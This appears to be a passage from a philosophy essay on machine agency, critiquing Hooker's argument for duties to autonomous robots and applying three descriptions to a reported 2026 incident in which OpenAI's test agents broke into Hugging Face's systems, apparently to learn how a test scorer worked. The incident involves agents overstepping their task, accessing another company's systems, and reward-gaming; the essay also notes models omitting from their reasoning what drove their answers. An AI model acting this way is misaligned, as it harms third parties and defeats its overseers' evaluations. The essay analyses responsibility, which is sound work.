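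In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues directly from agency to duties. He calls behaviour an action if it can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation. He gives the example of a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic has advised it to stay away from water until he can apply a coating. Hooker holds that if the owner can regularly talk with the robot in this way, he may rationally regard it as an agent, even if he can predict everything it does from its program.

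Hooker concluded that the owner must not lie to such a robot merely for convenience, throw it away because he wants a new one, or lock it in a closet against its will while it is behaving properly. He based these duties on the generality of reasons. If I override another agent's plans for some reason, I accept that anyone with the same reason may override mine, and so I have decided that I should not do what I decide to do. The duties don't depend on the robot's welfare, and Hooker doubted that machines are similar enough to living, sentient beings for us to owe them happiness.

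The contradiction follows only if the owner's reason for throwing out the robot also applies to the owner. An owner who throws out a robot because it is an outdated appliance hasn't accepted that anybody may throw *him* out, since he isn't an appliance. Hooker could reply that the relevant feature is being an agent, not being an appliance. That may be right, but the argument was meant to prove it.

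Suppose a robot plans to vacuum the hall at three o'clock, but its owner shuts it in a closet. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, and they could say that the failed plan is bad for the robot. Those who think that only pleasure and suffering count would disagree, unless the robot feels something. The first view also needs a limit, because otherwise it would imply that we harm a chess program whenever we beat it.

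Hooker gives a partial limit, though a strange one. He argues that we are committed to regarding a clever machine as an agent if we choose to deal with it as one, and he expects that we will, but he isn't certain that anyone must regard it that way. An owner who talks to his robot would then owe it more than a neighbour who owns an identical robot and never asks it anything. If agency gives the robot moral status, it shouldn't lose that status because its owner doesn't talk to it. Hooker notes that people have refused to regard other human beings as agents, with terrible results.

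Hooker's notion of action also differs from Anscombe's. He holds that unethical behaviour isn't action at all, because the reasoning behind it contradicts itself. For Anscombe, the man who poisons the water supply is clearly acting intentionally, and we can ask him why he is doing it. If Hooker were right, either the poisoning would be ethical or the man wouldn't be acting. Someone can accept duties to artificial agents without accepting this part of Hooker's theory.

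### One intrusion under three descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The same events can be described as a series of tool calls, as a failure to keep to an assigned task, or as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

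A *tool call* is a piece of a model's output that makes another program carry out a command. A list of tool calls shows how each change in a computer came about, which helps people repair the damage and close the gaps. It also helps identify whoever gave the agents their tools and left them a way out of the test. But the list doesn't show what the commands were for, and a command that did harm here could be routine in another setting.

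Calling the intrusion a failure to keep to an assigned task means judging it by the standard the testers set when they assigned the task. That standard explains why the intrusion was a fault and not an impressive result. The agents departed from their instructions if the testers told them to stay away from other companies' systems, but if the testers only assumed they would, part of the fault lies in what the testers left out. Under this description, the people who set the task and trained the agents are answerable in both cases. It remains unclear whether the agents malfunctioned, as a calculator does, or pursued something else, as an employee might.

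The third description attributes an aim to the agents, and it supports predictions that the other two don't. If the agents had been given a full account of how the scorer worked, they should have had much less reason to break in. Researchers could test this by rerunning the agents in a closed copy of the environment, with and without that account. The third description is also the only one that answers Anscombe's question "Why?" when it asks for a reason.

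METR's wording was cautious. Understanding the scorer could be an aim that investigators found useful for describing the agents' behavior, even if the agents did not see their behavior that way. The aim would be the agents' own only if a plan to understand the scorer guided what they did and they knew of that plan without having to observe themselves. An agent's written reasoning would be evidence for this, but models have often left out of their reasoning what determined their answers.

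The third description makes OpenAI's position harder to defend in one respect, though it may seem to move the blame to the agents, from whom nobody can collect damages. A company that trains agents to get high scores has some reason to expect them to take an interest in how scoring works, and an aim it could have foreseen excuses it less than a random fault would. Johnson's landmine is a closer comparison than her program that infects computers, because the soldiers didn't mean to kill the child, while whoever released the program wanted it to get in. But soldiers who lay a mine do intend it to explode under somebody, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company.

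The rule about electronic agents does not help Hugging Face, because the Act covers only parties who have agreed to do business electronically. A civil claim for carelessness could go ahead under any of the three descriptions. A criminal charge might be harder to bring, because laws against breaking into computers commonly require that a person broke in knowingly or intentionally. If only the agents aimed to break in, there may be nobody to convict.

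OpenAI could stop the agents without settling their moral status. Even Hooker allows coercion that only prevents unethical behaviour, and if the agents have no moral status, stopping them needs no justification. Whether their output is called an action matters more for what the engineers do next. Closing the route the agents used would prevent the same series of tool calls, but if the agents still aimed to find out how the scorer worked, they could look for another route.
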